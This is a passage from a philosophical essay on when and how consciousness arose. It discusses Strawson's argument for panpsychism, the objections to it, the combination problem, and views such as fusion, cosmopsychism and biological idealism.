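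Tye suggests that the brain might have a switch for consciousness in the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex. In 2014 doctors reported that a woman with epilepsy became unresponsive whenever they stimulated a point near the claustrum, and recovered when they stopped. But a patient of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio is conscious without a working claustrum. Even if we found a switch, we would learn how consciousness turns on and off in a fully evolved brain, but we still wouldn't know whether it evolved suddenly.

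Better evidence for a threshold would show that many abilities and patterns of brain activity change together at one point as some measurable feature of nervous systems gradually increases, and that few animals are intermediate. It would also show that, in people, the same point separates reports of experience from reports of none. The jump in integration that Feinberg predicts between simple and sentient animals could provide the first two findings, but only human reports could connect it with experience.

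A gap between living species would be weak evidence by itself, because the animals that once filled it may have died out. Godfrey-Smith points out that no animal today has half a nervous system, although nervous systems almost certainly evolved slowly.

### What "first" could mean

If an exact line separates conscious systems from non-conscious ones, the first conscious system was an individual, and in principle it had a time of birth. That individual may not have been very important, because offspring vary and its young could have fallen back below the line. Members of the same population could have crossed it independently many times before all their descendants stayed above it. If vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods became conscious separately, each group had its own first conscious individual, and the earliest of these was the first conscious animal only because its group happened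 to cross the line sooner.

A physical threshold would give a similar history, but with a slightly less sharp boundary between systems that were conscious and those that were not. It would also make separate origins easier to understand, since different kinds of nervous system could reach the same threshold in different ways. But researchers would need to check that it was the same threshold in each case, because an octopus's brain, for example, might cross one unrelated to experience.

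If experience has borderline cases, "the first conscious animal" is like "the first tall building". We can name buildings that are definitely tall and say roughly when they began to appear, but it would be a mistake to look for the very first one. Feinberg and Mallatt's dates of 560 to 520 million years ago could then reflect a period of transition as well as uncertainty about the fossils. The ancestors of octopuses may have made their own transition much later, when fish were already definitely conscious.

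On Godfrey-Smith's view, even the order in which lineages became conscious is uncertain. One lineage might have developed a unified point of view early and strong feelings late, while another did the reverse. Which of them became conscious first would then depend on which features one counted, just as it would if one asked which became complex first.

If everything is conscious, experience is as old as matter, and no animal was the first to have it. A panpsychist such as Tye, who denies that rocks have experiences of their own, still has to say when an animal first had one. If nothing is conscious, the only question is when animals acquired certain abilities, which biologists can date separately for each lineage.

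## The argument that consciousness must be fundamental

Tye concluded that consciousness was always there because he could find no acceptable point where it might have begun. In *Realistic Monism*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (2006) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on borderline cases. He argues that experience could never have emerged from matter that wholly lacked it, however gradual the change. He addresses the argument to physicalists, and thinks that anyone who believes everything is physical has to become a panpsychist.

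### Strawson's argument

Strawson uses the word "ultimates" for the basic constituents of the physical world, whether these turn out to be particles, fields, strings or something else. His argument has seven steps:

1. Experience is real, and nothing is more certain than this.
2. Everything real and concrete is physical, so experience is physical.
3. Everything physical consists of ultimates.
4. If one thing emerges from another, it depends wholly on that other thing.
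5. This dependence cannot be brute. Something in the nature of the base must account for what emerges from it.
6. Nothing in the nature of wholly non-experiential matter could account for experience.
7. Therefore at least some ultimates already involve experience.

A brute fact has no explanation at all, unlike a fact that nobody has explained yet. This is why Strawson says that even God could not understand brute emergence.

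Strawson uses "physical" in an unusual way. Many physicalists think physics could in principle describe the whole nature of everything. Strawson rejects this because he thinks no description in the terms of physics could capture what experiences are like. He calls something physical if it belongs to the same general kind as tables, chairs and experiences. He accepts that experience is just neurons firing, but he thinks there is more to neurons than physicists and physiologists can record.

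His example of emergence that makes sense is liquidity. No single water molecule is liquid, but at the right temperatures water molecules slide past each other instead of locking into a rigid lattice, and a collection of molecules that behaves this way simply is a liquid. The whole explanation uses a small family of concepts, such as shape, size, mass, charge, position and motion. The same family of concepts explains the hexagonal cells that form in a thin layer of oil heated evenly from below. To see how complete the explanation of liquidity is, we have to set aside how water looks and feels, since those are experiences.

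Strawson thinks nothing similar could work for experience. He argues that we could use the positions and charges of particles in the brain to work out further facts about positions and charges, including how the hand will move, but never that the person feels pain. He imagines a machine that copies a child atom by atom. Scientists could explain in detail how the copy breathes, grows and digests, but not why it feels anything. He gives the same answer to people who expect the mystery of consciousness to disappear as the mystery of life did.

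The contrast with liquidity convincingly describes what people can currently explain. But Levine accepted the same contrast and still allowed that pain might just be the firing of nerve fibres. Strawson needs the stronger claim that non-experiential matter could not produce experience even if we knew everything about it.

To support the stronger claim, Strawson looks for a change as great as that from no experience to experience. He imagines someone claiming that the ultimates are mathematical points with no size, and that these points make up objects with a real size when they stand in the right relations. He finds this absurd, and thinks the emergence of experience from things without experience is absurd in the same way.

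Many people will not share Strawson's reaction. In geometry, a line one metre long consists of points that each have zero length. Its length comes from the distances between the points, not from adding up their lengths. The standard theory of particle physics also treats electrons as points. Strawson replies that nothing concrete could exist at a mathematical point, because there would be no room for it, and that a particle with a field is already spread out in space. He then offers a more extreme comparison, in which things with no location produce space.

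But Strawson acknowledges that some physicists take the emergence of space seriously. If they turned out to be right, he says, this would show only that the emergence of space is a smaller change than the emergence of experience. The comparison is therefore useless as evidence, because Strawson would use the impossibility of emergent space to support his view but would not count its possibility against that view. He admits that his only further reply to someone who thinks experience might emerge is to appeal to the simplicity of his own view.

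### What physics leaves out

The appeal to simplicity depends on an idea that Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington both developed in the late 1920s. Physicists learn about matter through its effects on instruments, and Eddington called the atom of physics "a schedule of pointer readings". Goff, in *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*, illustrates the idea with the electron. It has a negative charge, so it repels other negative charges and attracts positive ones. It has mass, so it resists acceleration and attracts other masses. These properties describe what the electron does, but not what it is in itself. Goff compares physics to a mathematical model in economics, which leaves out what people are buying and selling.

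The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* sets out a common objection to the view that there is nothing more to an electron than what it does. To know what flammability is, we have to know what burning is. If burning is also only a tendency to produce another effect, we have to know what that effect is, and so on forever. Russell warned that unless this process has a limit, "all the things in the world will merely be each other's washing".

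Eddington noticed that the one piece of matter each of us knows from the inside is our own brain, and there we find experience. He thought it "rather silly" to suppose that matter has a nature incompatible with thought and then wonder where thought comes from. It would be simpler to suppose that the rest of matter has a nature continuous with the part we know.

Philosophers call views of this kind Russellian monism. These views would also help with Kim's problem about the hot pan. If pain is what a certain brain process is in itself, then pain makes the hand withdraw whenever the brain process does, and physics needs no extra forces. This would be an advantage over versions of strong emergentism in which experience has no effects.

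Critics question whether matter needs a hidden nature. The philosopher William Lycan suggests that a particle may be nothing more than its relations to other things. David Rosenthal thinks that physicists already know more about matter than its structure, because they know about mass, spin and charge. Strawson replies that we know what these properties do but not what they are in themselves. According to Stubenberg, in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*, William Seager concluded that this part of Strawson's case fails if matter consists only of relations, though Seager also listed six difficulties for that view.

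Even if matter does have a hidden nature, the inference from brains to all other matter is weak. We can know a thing from the inside only if it has experience, so every piece of matter we know this way will involve experience, whether experience occurs in all matter or only in a few animals. We therefore cannot use these cases to decide between the two possibilities.

Goff relies on simplicity instead. He points out that physicists preferred Einstein's theory of relativity to Lorentz's earlier theory because it was simpler, although both fitted the evidence and Einstein's conflicted more with common sense. That is a fair answer to people who dismiss panpsychism just because it sounds strange. But Einstein and Lorentz had worked out what their theories implied, so physicists could compare them. Strawson says that his own proposal is very general and offers nothing for scientists to test. Russell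 and Eddington have shown only that physics is compatible with experience existing throughout nature.

### The replies of 2006

Strawson's article appeared with seventeen commentaries, only two of them by panpsychists. Several commentators complained that his view was not physicalism. Colin McGinn said that Strawson might as well call ocean waves spiritual. Fiona Macpherson classified the view as property dualism, which holds that there is one kind of thing with two kinds of property. Smart (2006), a pioneer of the theory that experiences are brain processes, objected that Strawson just adds experience to the physicalist's list of what exists. Smart wrote that there are physical and chemical theories of how nerves transmit signals, but none of the feelings that Strawson has in mind.

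In his reply to the commentators in *Panpsychism?*, Strawson (2006) stresses that his argument concerns what follows if physicalism is true. He also becomes willing to give up the word "physical". He denies any real distinction between a thing and its properties, so he thinks that two fundamentally different kinds of property would require two kinds of thing. This pushes him towards "pure panpsychism", the view that only experience exists. Few of the physicalists he set out to persuade would recognise this view as their own.

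Other commentators, including Lycan and Rosenthal, rejected the assumption that nobody can explain experience in non-experiential terms. Strawson answered that such explanations deny the existence of what they claim to explain. Lycan called the assumption highly contentious and Strawson called it a necessary truth, so neither gave the other much reason to change his mind.

Many physicalists avoid this dispute by saying that pain is identical to a brain process, although nobody could deduce the identity. Strawson accepts the identity and infers that some matter is experiential, since a brain process that is identical to pain is itself an experience. This is correct, but it applies to the process as a whole. In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of cells, none of which is itself a glider. Strawson still has to show that experience could not belong only to the whole process before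 he can conclude that its particles are experiential.

Daniel Stoljar found a more serious problem. Strawson argues that we know almost nothing about what matter is in itself, so it could involve experience. But he also claims to know that matter without experience could never produce it. If we know so little about matter, it might have some non-experiential property that would explain experience.

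*Ignorance and Imagination*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes an example from Stoljar. Some slugs live on a mosaic and puzzle over its circles. The circles are made of tiles shaped like slices of pie. The slugs don't know about these tiles, so they conclude that the facts about circles must go beyond all the non-circular facts. If they learned about the tiles, the puzzle would disappear.

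Strawson answers, "I am not a radical Ignorantist". He says that our general ignorance leaves intact the intuition that experience cannot come from what lacks it, and he compares denying this intuition to saying that a statement might follow from its own negation. But slices of pie can make up a circle though no slice is a circle, and Strawson himself agrees that liquids come from things that are not liquid. Whether experience is an exception depends on what non-experiential properties there are, and by his own account we don't know. His intuition might be right, but it cannot support an argument that also depends on so much ignorance. Peter Simons similarly called it presumptuous to conclude, from our present inability to see how experience emerges, that it cannot emerge naturally.

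The final step to panpsychism needs another assumption. Strawson's seven steps show at most that some ultimates involve experience. He thinks all of them probably do, because he would bet against such a deep division at the most basic level of nature. But electrons have electric charge and neutrinos have none, and physicists aren't troubled by this difference. Seager pointed out that neutrinos aren't suitable material for a brain, so what we learn from brains may not apply to them.

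McGinn also asked why we need such big brains if particles already have experiences. Strawson can answer that evolution arranged simple experiences into complex ones, as it arranged simple matter into bodies. He thinks a particle's experience may differ from a sea snail's as much as an electron differs from the snail, and that we may be as unable to imagine it as the sensations of an unknown sense. The evolutionary answer gives brains a role, but it doesn't explain how simple experiences combine, which is the combination problem.

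### Are brute laws any worse here than in physics?

Strawson calls brute emergence a miracle that happens every time an animal has an experience. Yet he is willing to accept that the ultimates have their basic properties for no reason. He therefore objects specifically to brute facts about what arises from what.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that this distinction matters. In *Headaches have themselves*, he points out that scientists explain the laws of liquids by the laws of molecules, and those by the laws of atoms, but that the explanations eventually stop. Nothing explains why the most basic laws hold. Perhaps one of them is that neurons of the right sort, put together in the right way, produce a subject of experience. If Strawson calls that a miracle, Fodor asks, "why isn't every basic law a miracle by definition?"

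Strawson fears that if we allow brute emergence, we can't rule anything out, including souls arising from matter or worthless metal turning into gold. But accepting one basic law doesn't commit us to accepting others. Physicists have good evidence for laws that prevent metals from changing in this way, and a law linking brains with experience could leave those laws in place. We should believe in a further law only if we need it to explain the evidence, and Strawson can hardly deny that the existence of experience is evidence, since he insists that experience is real.

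Strawson also claims that emergence is by definition never brute, but that would only be a reason to use another word for brute cases. Frank Jackson suggested in his commentary that fundamental laws might lead from complex arrangements of unconscious things to consciousness, without emergence in Strawson's sense. Stubenberg wonders whether this is anything more than brute emergence under a different name. It probably isn't, but Strawson's definition doesn't show that such laws are impossible.

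McGinn and Macpherson similarly proposed that experience might be as basic as space and time, and become attached to brains once they are complex enough. Strawson replies that his opponents, as physicalists, already believe that the facts about the smallest things determine all the others, a belief the panpsychist Sam Coleman had labelled "smallism". This reply is fair to the people Strawson was addressing, but strong emergentists reject smallism, so his argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

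There is still something to be said against a basic law of emergence, and it concerns the law's complexity. The electric force between two charges at rest is

*F* = *k* *q*₁*q*₂/*r*²

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the charges, *r* is the distance between them, and *k* is a constant. This law fits on one line and applies to every pair of charges in the universe. A law about brains might have to specify how millions of neurons are connected, and it would have had nothing to apply to for most of history. Fodor concedes that such a law would be shocking, because scientists have always assumed that the basic laws concern the smallest things. He also notes that nobody has shown this assumption must be true.

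The complexity counts more heavily against strong emergence under some possible laws than others. The law might look no stranger than the law for charges if a short formula picked out all and only the conscious systems, as supporters of integrated information theory hope theirs does. But if the law needed a separate clause for each kind of brain and each kind of sensation, most scientists would reasonably suspect that they had missed a deeper explanation.

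### Different ways of being fundamental

People who agree that experience is fundamental can disagree about almost everything else, including whether there was any experience before there was life.

| View | What is basic | When experience began |
|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism | The experience of matter's smallest constituents | With matter itself |
| Panprotopsychism | Properties that are not experiences but from which experience follows | When these properties first combined in the right way |
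| Cosmopsychism | The experience of the universe as a whole | With the universe |
| Idealism | Experience, with matter as the way it appears | It was always there |
| Basic psychophysical laws | Laws that link physical organisation with experience | When something first satisfied the laws |

Panpsychists claim only that a stone's basic constituents, such as electrons, have some extremely simple kind of experience. They rarely think that electrons have hopes or beliefs, or that the stone as a whole feels anything.

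Panprotopsychists think even this is too much. In their view, the basic constituents have special properties that are not experiences but from which a perfect reasoner could deduce experience. Without the condition about deduction, the view would include ordinary physicalism, since every physicalist thinks experience arises from things that are not experiences. The condition also separates the view from O'Connor and Wong's idea that matter has a hidden disposition to produce experience, because listing such a disposition need not make its effects any easier to understand.

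Coleman's version, called panqualityism, suggests that the special properties are qualities like those we experience when we see colours or feel pain. He thinks that matter contains these qualities, but that nobody experiences them until they play the right role in an organism's thinking. This will not be very helpful to someone who finds it hard to imagine a pain that nobody feels.

Strawson rejects all such views with a dilemma: either the special properties are already experiential and panpsychism is true, or they are not and the original gap remains. But the second half of the dilemma just repeats his claim that nothing non-experiential could account for experience. Thomas Nagel's similar argument from 1979 is more careful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel assumed that organisms consist of ordinary matter, that mental states are real, that they follow intelligibly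 from the properties of an organism's parts, and that they do not follow from the organism's physical properties alone. He called his conclusion panpsychism, but his premises also allow for panprotopsychism.

Stoljar thinks in *Underestimating the World* that Strawson's argument also establishes no more than this. He considers "panprotopsychism" a misleading name for the modest view that the world's basic elements can somehow combine to produce consciousness, just as they combine to produce chicken salt or the seafront promenade in Nice.

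Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is basic, and that facts about its parts, including animals and atoms, depend on facts about the whole. On this view, the universe has the basic experience, but it need not think or plan, and its experience might be a mess. Strawson's seven steps would not lead to this view, because he assumes that everything consists of many small ultimates.

Idealists go further and treat matter as the way experience appears. The best-known recent version, Bernardo Kastrup's analytic idealism, holds that individual minds are parts of one universal consciousness that have become separated from the rest. He compares them to whirlpools in an ocean. From the outside, a separated mind looks like a living body. On this account, firing neurons are what experience looks like to an observer, and they do not produce it.

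Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, build on Kastrup's theory and call their version biological idealism. They argue that a subject exists only where something actively keeps itself separate from its surroundings, and that only living systems that produce their own parts, such as Thompson's bacterium, can do this. By this standard, stones are not subjects. Bekkers and Ciaunica conclude that present AI systems are not subjects either, even if they produce convincing pleas for their lives.

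Bekkers and Ciaunica say that idealism removes the hard problem, but their argument uses "experience" in two senses. One is the usual sense, and the other is the process of living through events, which continues in dreamless sleep. A patient who loses a toe under anaesthetic experiences the loss in the second sense but doesn't feel it. They start from the certainty that we have experience in the first sense and conclude that the whole universe is experiential in the second. That doesn't follow, and the hard problem remains, because we still don't know why the patient feels something when awake and nothing under the anaesthetic.

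They also say physicalists assume too much by believing in a universe independent of minds. But their own universal field exists independently of every individual subject, and they deny that it is a conscious mind in any human sense, so it is hard to see how their view assumes less. Because they tie subjects to living bodies, their view also implies that there was a first subject, which presumably appeared with the first life.

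Chalmers proposes psychophysical laws that are fundamental in another way. They may apply only to systems with a certain organisation, in which case an electron has no experience. Chalmers has also taken panpsychism seriously, so he is not committed to this restriction.

A view on which the basic laws of experience apply only to complex systems is emergentist by Broad's definition. It also treats experience as fundamental, because a complete list of the world's basic features would have to include it. These two claims are consistent because a law can hold before anything satisfies its conditions. The laws of experience could be as old as the universe even if no experience occurred until the first suitable brain existed.

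The fossils would be the same whether or not consciousness is weakly emergent, and whether or not electrons have experience. Feinberg and Mallatt could therefore be right about all their dates even if they are wrong about weak emergence. Strawson could also be right that experience doesn't follow from non-experiential matter but wrong that electrons have it.

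## Whether treating consciousness as fundamental avoids emergence

If Strawson is right that every electron has some faint experience, panpsychists would still have to explain why a person has experiences too, and why these are of kitchens and headaches rather than whatever electrons feel. This is the combination problem. If panpsychists can solve it only with a law by which new subjects arise when matter reaches a certain organisation, they must accept the kind of emergence they wanted to avoid.

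### Twelve men and a sentence

James set out the problem in 1890, though he understood the appeal of the view he was attacking. He wrote that if evolution is to work smoothly, consciousness must have been "present at the very origin of things". Saying that the first consciousness was tiny doesn't help. James compared this to a girl in a novel who excuses her illegitimate baby by saying it was very small.

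He objected to the next step, in which atoms of feeling join to make minds. If twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody thinks the whole sentence, however close together they stand and however hard each man thinks of his word. Similarly, a hundred feelings packed together are still a hundred feelings. A hundred-and-first feeling that belonged to the whole group would be a new fact. A "curious physical law" might produce it whenever the hundred came together, but nobody could deduce the new feeling from the original hundred.

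James also pointed to brain injuries. If damage cuts the nerve paths between a man's hearing centre and the rest of his cortex, the words he hears lose contact with his other ideas. If feelings combined by themselves, the cut should not stop them. A panpsychist can sensibly answer that feelings combine only where the matter is suitably connected, but this gives the organisation of the nervous system much the same role that emergentists give it.

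James, who later became a panpsychist, denied that anything combines, so his argument would rule out molecules and houses as well as combined minds. He thought water was just the old atoms in new positions, with new effects on other things. Most philosophers believe in molecules and houses, so the modern version of the problem is narrower. Once the bricks are in place, the house must exist, but it seems possible for the hundred feelings to exist without a hundred-and-first.

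### Subjects, qualities and structure

In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers divides the problem into three. The first is James's problem of how multiple subjects could make up another subject.

The second problem concerns the variety of experience. Physicists describe matter with a handful of basic properties, such as mass and charge. If each of these is a simple quality of experience, there are only a few such qualities, yet people experience a huge variety of colours, smells, tastes and pains. Chalmers calls this the palette problem. Panpsychists could avoid it by supposing that matter has as many basic qualities as people experience. But then there would be far more qualities than physical properties for them to underlie, and most of the qualities would have no effects unless physics is much more complicated than it appears.

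The third problem is that experience does not seem to share the brain's physical structure. A white wall looks smooth and continuous, but the viewer's brain consists of separate cells in folded tissue. If experience is what matter is like in itself, simple experiences should combine into something with the structure of a brain. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that experience has the structure of the information in the brain rather than of its physical layout. But information is only one of many patterns in the brain, and panpsychists would have to explain why experiences combine according to that one. Chalmers doubts that they can do this without adding a basic law.

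Solving one problem may not help with the others. For example, an account of how subjects merge might not explain why the merged subject sees blue.

### Goff's objection and his later views

Goff (2006) replied to Strawson in *Experiences Don't Sum* that panpsychism needs a brute emergence of its own. If each of a billion particles in a brain felt slightly pained, he argued, nothing about their arrangement would explain why there should also be a further subject, the person. Strawson had said that the step from simple to complex experience stays within one kind of thing, as the step from molecules to liquid does. Goff answered that this doesn't help, because subjects can't join together.

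He also argued that even if feelings could add up, they could not produce a new feeling. Suppose ten particles, each in slight pain, make up a larger subject in severe pain. If one particle's experience is part of the larger subject's experience, then what it feels like to be that particle must be part of what it feels like to be the larger subject, but the larger subject doesn't feel slight pain.

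This second argument is less convincing. A severe pain might contain slight pains, just as a ten-kilogram sack can contain ten one-kilogram bags without weighing one kilogram. Goff's best answer is that people in severe pain don't notice a collection of slight pains, so the panpsychist has to say that introspection misses them. That would be awkward for Strawson, whose case against ordinary physicalism relies on introspection to reveal what experience really is. If introspection can miss billions of tiny feelings, it might also fail to reveal that pain is an ordinary physical process.

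Goff has since become a leading panpsychist and has tried several solutions. One is "phenomenal bonding", a relation between subjects that makes them compose a further subject. Physics doesn't describe what spatial relations are in themselves, so they might be phenomenal bonding. Chalmers considers this one of the more promising ideas, but notes that everything in the universe is spatially related to everything else. If bonding passes along a chain of particles, the whole universe may be a single subject. If it doesn't, there may be a separate subject for each bonded pair, and it is hard to see how a subject the size of a brain could form.

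In his article against constitutive Russellian monism, Goff argued that if consciousness is basic in particles, it must be basic in people too. A crowd is nothing more than its members, but a demon conjured up by a crowd of wizards would be something extra, and on this argument a person's mind is more like the demon. Goff therefore proposed an "intelligible emergentism", in which the experiences of particles cause a new subject that a perfect reasoner could predict. Similarly, anyone who knew that an all-powerful God had willed light to exist could infer that it would, although the light would be a new thing.

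Emergence of this kind would not be brute. But nobody has found premises that would let someone infer a person's experience from the experiences of particles. Goff relies on bonding to supply them, and nobody knows what bonding is. For now, his proposal differs from Broad's trans-ordinal laws mainly in that Goff hopes someone will find an explanation.

### Minds that overlap

In *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs holds that every collection of matter is conscious, including a table, the air in a room and the solar system. Most panpsychists try to avoid this consequence, but Roelofs accepts it. The central principle is that whenever a part of something has an experience, the whole has that same experience.

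In *Combining Minds*, a review of Roelofs's book, Schwitzgebel (2021) compares consciousness to mass. If a person weighs 70 kilograms and their brain weighs 1.5, the two together weigh 70 kilograms, not 71.5, because the brain's mass is already part of the person's. In the same way, any consciousness the solar system had would be nothing in addition to the consciousness of its parts.

One objection is that experiences are private. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sam Coleman argues that having a point of view partly means having certain experiences and no others. If one subject sees only red and another only blue, a mind that combined their points of view would have to see only red and also only blue. But the combined mind could share the experience of red without sharing the absence of blue, just as a house can have windows even if one of its rooms has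 none. Roelofs thinks that distinct subjects can probably have unified experiences only if they overlap or one is part of the other. On that view, two neighbours' experiences would still be private from each other.

Roelofs adds a second principle, that some basic physical relation unifies the experiences of the particles it connects. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of particles having experiences that no whole shares. If so, the sharing is either a further law or a necessary truth that nobody can explain. Roelofs still needs brute principles, but the sharing principle is short and applies to everything, without a special threshold for brains.

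Roelofs proposes that qualities combine by blending. Someone who smells two unfamiliar things at once may notice only one smell, and seeing orange may be a way of experiencing red and yellow together without telling them apart. James had objected that nobody can make a feeling of yellow by combining feelings of red and green. Roelofs needs to show that the experiences themselves blend, not just their causes. The smell example doesn't settle this, because two chemicals could produce a single new experience in the brain without first producing two separate ones.

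On this account, the organisation of an animal's body and brain determines what the animal can do with experience, such as attend to it, remember it or report it, but doesn't create it. Roelofs accepts that the panpsychist's easy "yes" doesn't answer people who ask whether fish are conscious, because they want to know whether fish have the kind of consciousness that people care about. Feinberg and Mallatt's brain features and Ginsburg and Jablonka's open-ended learning could then mark when experience became rich and organised.

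Roelofs's view also makes gradual change easier to accept. If surgeons slowly connected two brains, no new subject would appear at any point, because the two brains together were already a subject. Only their degree of integration would change. But a person doesn't seem to have a vast mixture of simple feelings. If organisation turns such a mixture into the experience of seeing a kitchen, Roelofs still has to explain how.

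### Subjects that fuse

William Seager and Hedda Hassel Mørch agree with James that a new mind is a new fact. They think that when simple subjects combine in the right way, they fuse into a single subject and no longer exist as they did before. It is as if the twelve men were replaced by one man thinking the whole sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seager thinks the fused brain has no parts at all. Mørch thinks it still has parts, but that these now depend on the brain for their existence, whereas before the fusion the brain depended on them.

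These views require a law of fusion specifying what organisation makes subjects fuse. Mørch uses integrated information theory for this, including its rule that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. The brain's organisation therefore plays the same role as in strong emergence, except that it fuses many simple subjects into one instead of producing experience where there was none.

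In an interview with the science journalist Horgan in *Beyond Physicalism*, Mørch said that human brains, or parts of them, are conscious as wholes, while tables are probably just collections of conscious particles. She left open whether insects, jellyfish and plants are conscious as wholes. She thinks that studies of human brains can tell us about animals fairly similar to us, but that jellyfish are too different, so she favours integrated information theory's approach of inferring the physical requirements for consciousness from the structure of experience.

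If experience is what matter is in itself, then something physical should also fuse when minds fuse. Chalmers suggests that the closest thing in physics is quantum entanglement, in which several particles have a joint state that their separate states do not determine. But there seems to be no stable entanglement of the right kind across a brain. Mørch adds that the evidence suggests the whole universe is entangled, so entanglement would not explain why a mind stops at the edge of a brain.

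If the fused subject has no physical counterpart, it either has no effects or has new powers that biologists should in principle be able to detect. Strong emergentists face the same problem, since biologists have found no sign of such powers.

Mørch replies that this emergence is at least partly intelligible. Turning simple experiences into a complex one does seem a smaller change than producing experience from matter that has none. But there is still a threshold, so there was a first animal whose particles fused into a single subject. Presumably the subject also breaks up whenever the animal falls into dreamless sleep, and another forms when it wakes.

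### A cosmic mind that divides

Cosmopsychists start with the experience of the whole universe, so they don't have to explain how smaller minds combine into larger ones. They have to explain instead how one mind could contain many. Reversing James's example shows the difficulty. A man who thinks a twelve-word sentence thinks every word in it, but it doesn't follow that there are twelve other thinkers, each aware of only one word.

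An animal's experience is also limited. Someone in a kitchen may have no idea what is happening next door, while the universe's experience presumably includes both rooms. A cosmopsychist can say that the kitchen experience is part of the cosmic one, but must also explain why there is someone who has only that part. Chalmers thinks this is as hard as explaining combination. The simpler view that each person is identical to the universe implies that everyone is the same subject with the same experiences, which is plainly false.

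Cosmopsychism may make the structure of an animal's experience easier to explain, because the experience would not have to copy the arrangement of the animal's particles. Many of its supporters think it handles the combination problem better than ordinary panpsychism does, and Goff has moved towards it. In 2019 he developed a version in which the universe responds to value, to explain why the laws of physics allow life, which is a much larger claim than is needed to explain an animal's experience.

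Cosmopsychists need a rule for how a single cosmic consciousness divides into separate subjects. The rule might be that a separate subject exists wherever matter is organised in a certain way. Bekkers and Ciaunica, who are idealists, hold that the division happens when a living system actively keeps itself apart from its surroundings. An animal's body would then explain why its experience is separate and limited, but not why there is experience at all.

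### Is combination a problem for everyone?

Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, points out that other theories have similar problems. Someone who sees a bus and hears its engine has both sensations in one experience. Every theory has to explain this unity, as well as how experience gets its structure and how new ranges of qualities arise. Mendelovici suggests that we don't yet know certain key facts about how mental things combine.

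She has a good point, because a physicalist can't explain the unity of experience just by showing that signals from the eyes and ears meet in the brain. But if panpsychists can appeal to an unknown fact about combination, physicalists can equally appeal to Stoljar's unknown fact about matter.

Schwitzgebel raises a related problem for biological theories. Some parts of a brain might pass any test for consciousness that the whole brain passes, and so might a large company or the gut's nervous system. Emergentists must accept these as additional conscious subjects or add a rule that excludes them. Panpsychists have an advantage here because they have thought more about how one subject could exist inside another, though they haven't agreed on an answer.

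### The accounts compared

The table uses Feinberg and Mallatt's theory as the example of weak emergence. A weak emergentist could put the threshold elsewhere, even at the first cell.

| Account | What it leaves unexplained | Cell, jellyfish and bee | Was there a beginning? | What it alone predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak emergence | Why certain brain activity is an experience | Only the bee has experience | Yes, 560–520 million years ago | Nothing yet |
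| Strong emergence without new powers | Why the psychophysical law holds | Depends on the law | Yes, when something first satisfied the law | Nothing |
| Strong emergence with new powers | Why the law holds and gives experience these powers | Depends on the law | Yes, when something first satisfied the law | Matter in conscious animals departs from known physics |
| Overlapping subjects (Roelofs) | Why wholes share their parts' experiences, and how qualities blend | All three have experience; organisation decides how rich it is | Not for experience; rich experience developed gradually | Nothing |
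| Fusion (Seager, Mørch) | Why subjects fuse at a certain organisation | Their particles have experience; the law decides which of the three is a single subject | Not for experience, but yes for the first animal with a mind of its own | Possibly a physical sign of fusion |
| Cosmopsychism | Why one mind contains separate, limited subjects | All three are part of the cosmic experience; the rule for division decides which has its own | Not for experience, but yes for the first animal with a mind of its own | Nothing yet |

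Most experiments could not settle the disagreement about a bee. Suppose a bee passes every test of learning and its brain shows every sign of integration found in conscious people. A weak emergentist could say that these processes are the bee's experience, and a strong emergentist that they satisfy a law linking such processes to experience. Roelofs could say that they organise experience that was already there, Mørch that they fuse the bee's particles into one subject, and a cosmopsychist that they separate the bee from the cosmic mind.

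The same is true of anaesthesia. When a volunteer wakes and reports having felt nothing, a fusionist can say the person's mind had broken up into simple subjects, while an emergentist can say no experience was left in the brain. Brain recordings and the report would be the same either way, because a particle can't report its experience.

New powers are the clearest exception. If physiologists found that cells in conscious brains behaved in ways that ordinary physics couldn't explain, this would count against weak emergence and Roelofs, who leaves all questions about causes to physics. It would fit strong emergence with new powers, but it could also fit fusion, so telling them apart would take further work. If physiologists keep finding no such behavior, strong emergence with new powers and fusion both become less likely, but the evidence still won't favor any one of the views that leave physics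 unchanged.

### Can simplicity decide?

Goff argues that panpsychism is simple because it posits few basic kinds of thing. But a theory with few kinds of thing can still need complicated laws.

Strong emergentists and panpsychists both need the laws of physics. Strong emergentists also need a rule that links an animal's organisation to its experience, while panpsychists need a description of the simplest experiences and a rule for combining them. From that description and rule, panpsychists must be able to work out everything that emergentists can work out from their single rule, including what it is like for a person to smell ammonia. Panpsychism has simpler laws only if its description and combination rule together are shorter than the emergentist's rule.

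That could be true, just as quantum mechanics made Broad's separate laws for chemical compounds unnecessary. But nobody has described what an electron experiences or given a rule that turns such experiences into the smell of ammonia. Roelofs's sharing principle is very simple, but it also needs an account of blending. The fusion view looks more complicated than strong emergence, since it has a law with a threshold and also attributes experience to every particle. It would be simpler overall only if starting with experience made the law much shorter.

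Panpsychists also have to fit the physical world into their theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Miri Albahari, who points out that only the subject has access to an experience, whereas any observer can measure a particle's mass. She doubts that private experiences could make up things that exist independently of observers. A panpsychist could say that matter also has a non-experiential nature, but the view would then lose much of the simplicity that Goff claims for it.

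Weak emergence would be the simplest account if scientists could derive experience from brain activity, because it would add no basic experiences and no psychophysical laws. Without such a derivation, physicalists have to rely on identities between experiences and brain states. If each kind of pain, colour and smell needed its own identity, the list would be no shorter than a strong emergentist's list of laws. A general principle that specified the right brain state for each experience would make the theory much simpler, but a strong emergentist could use the same principle as a law.
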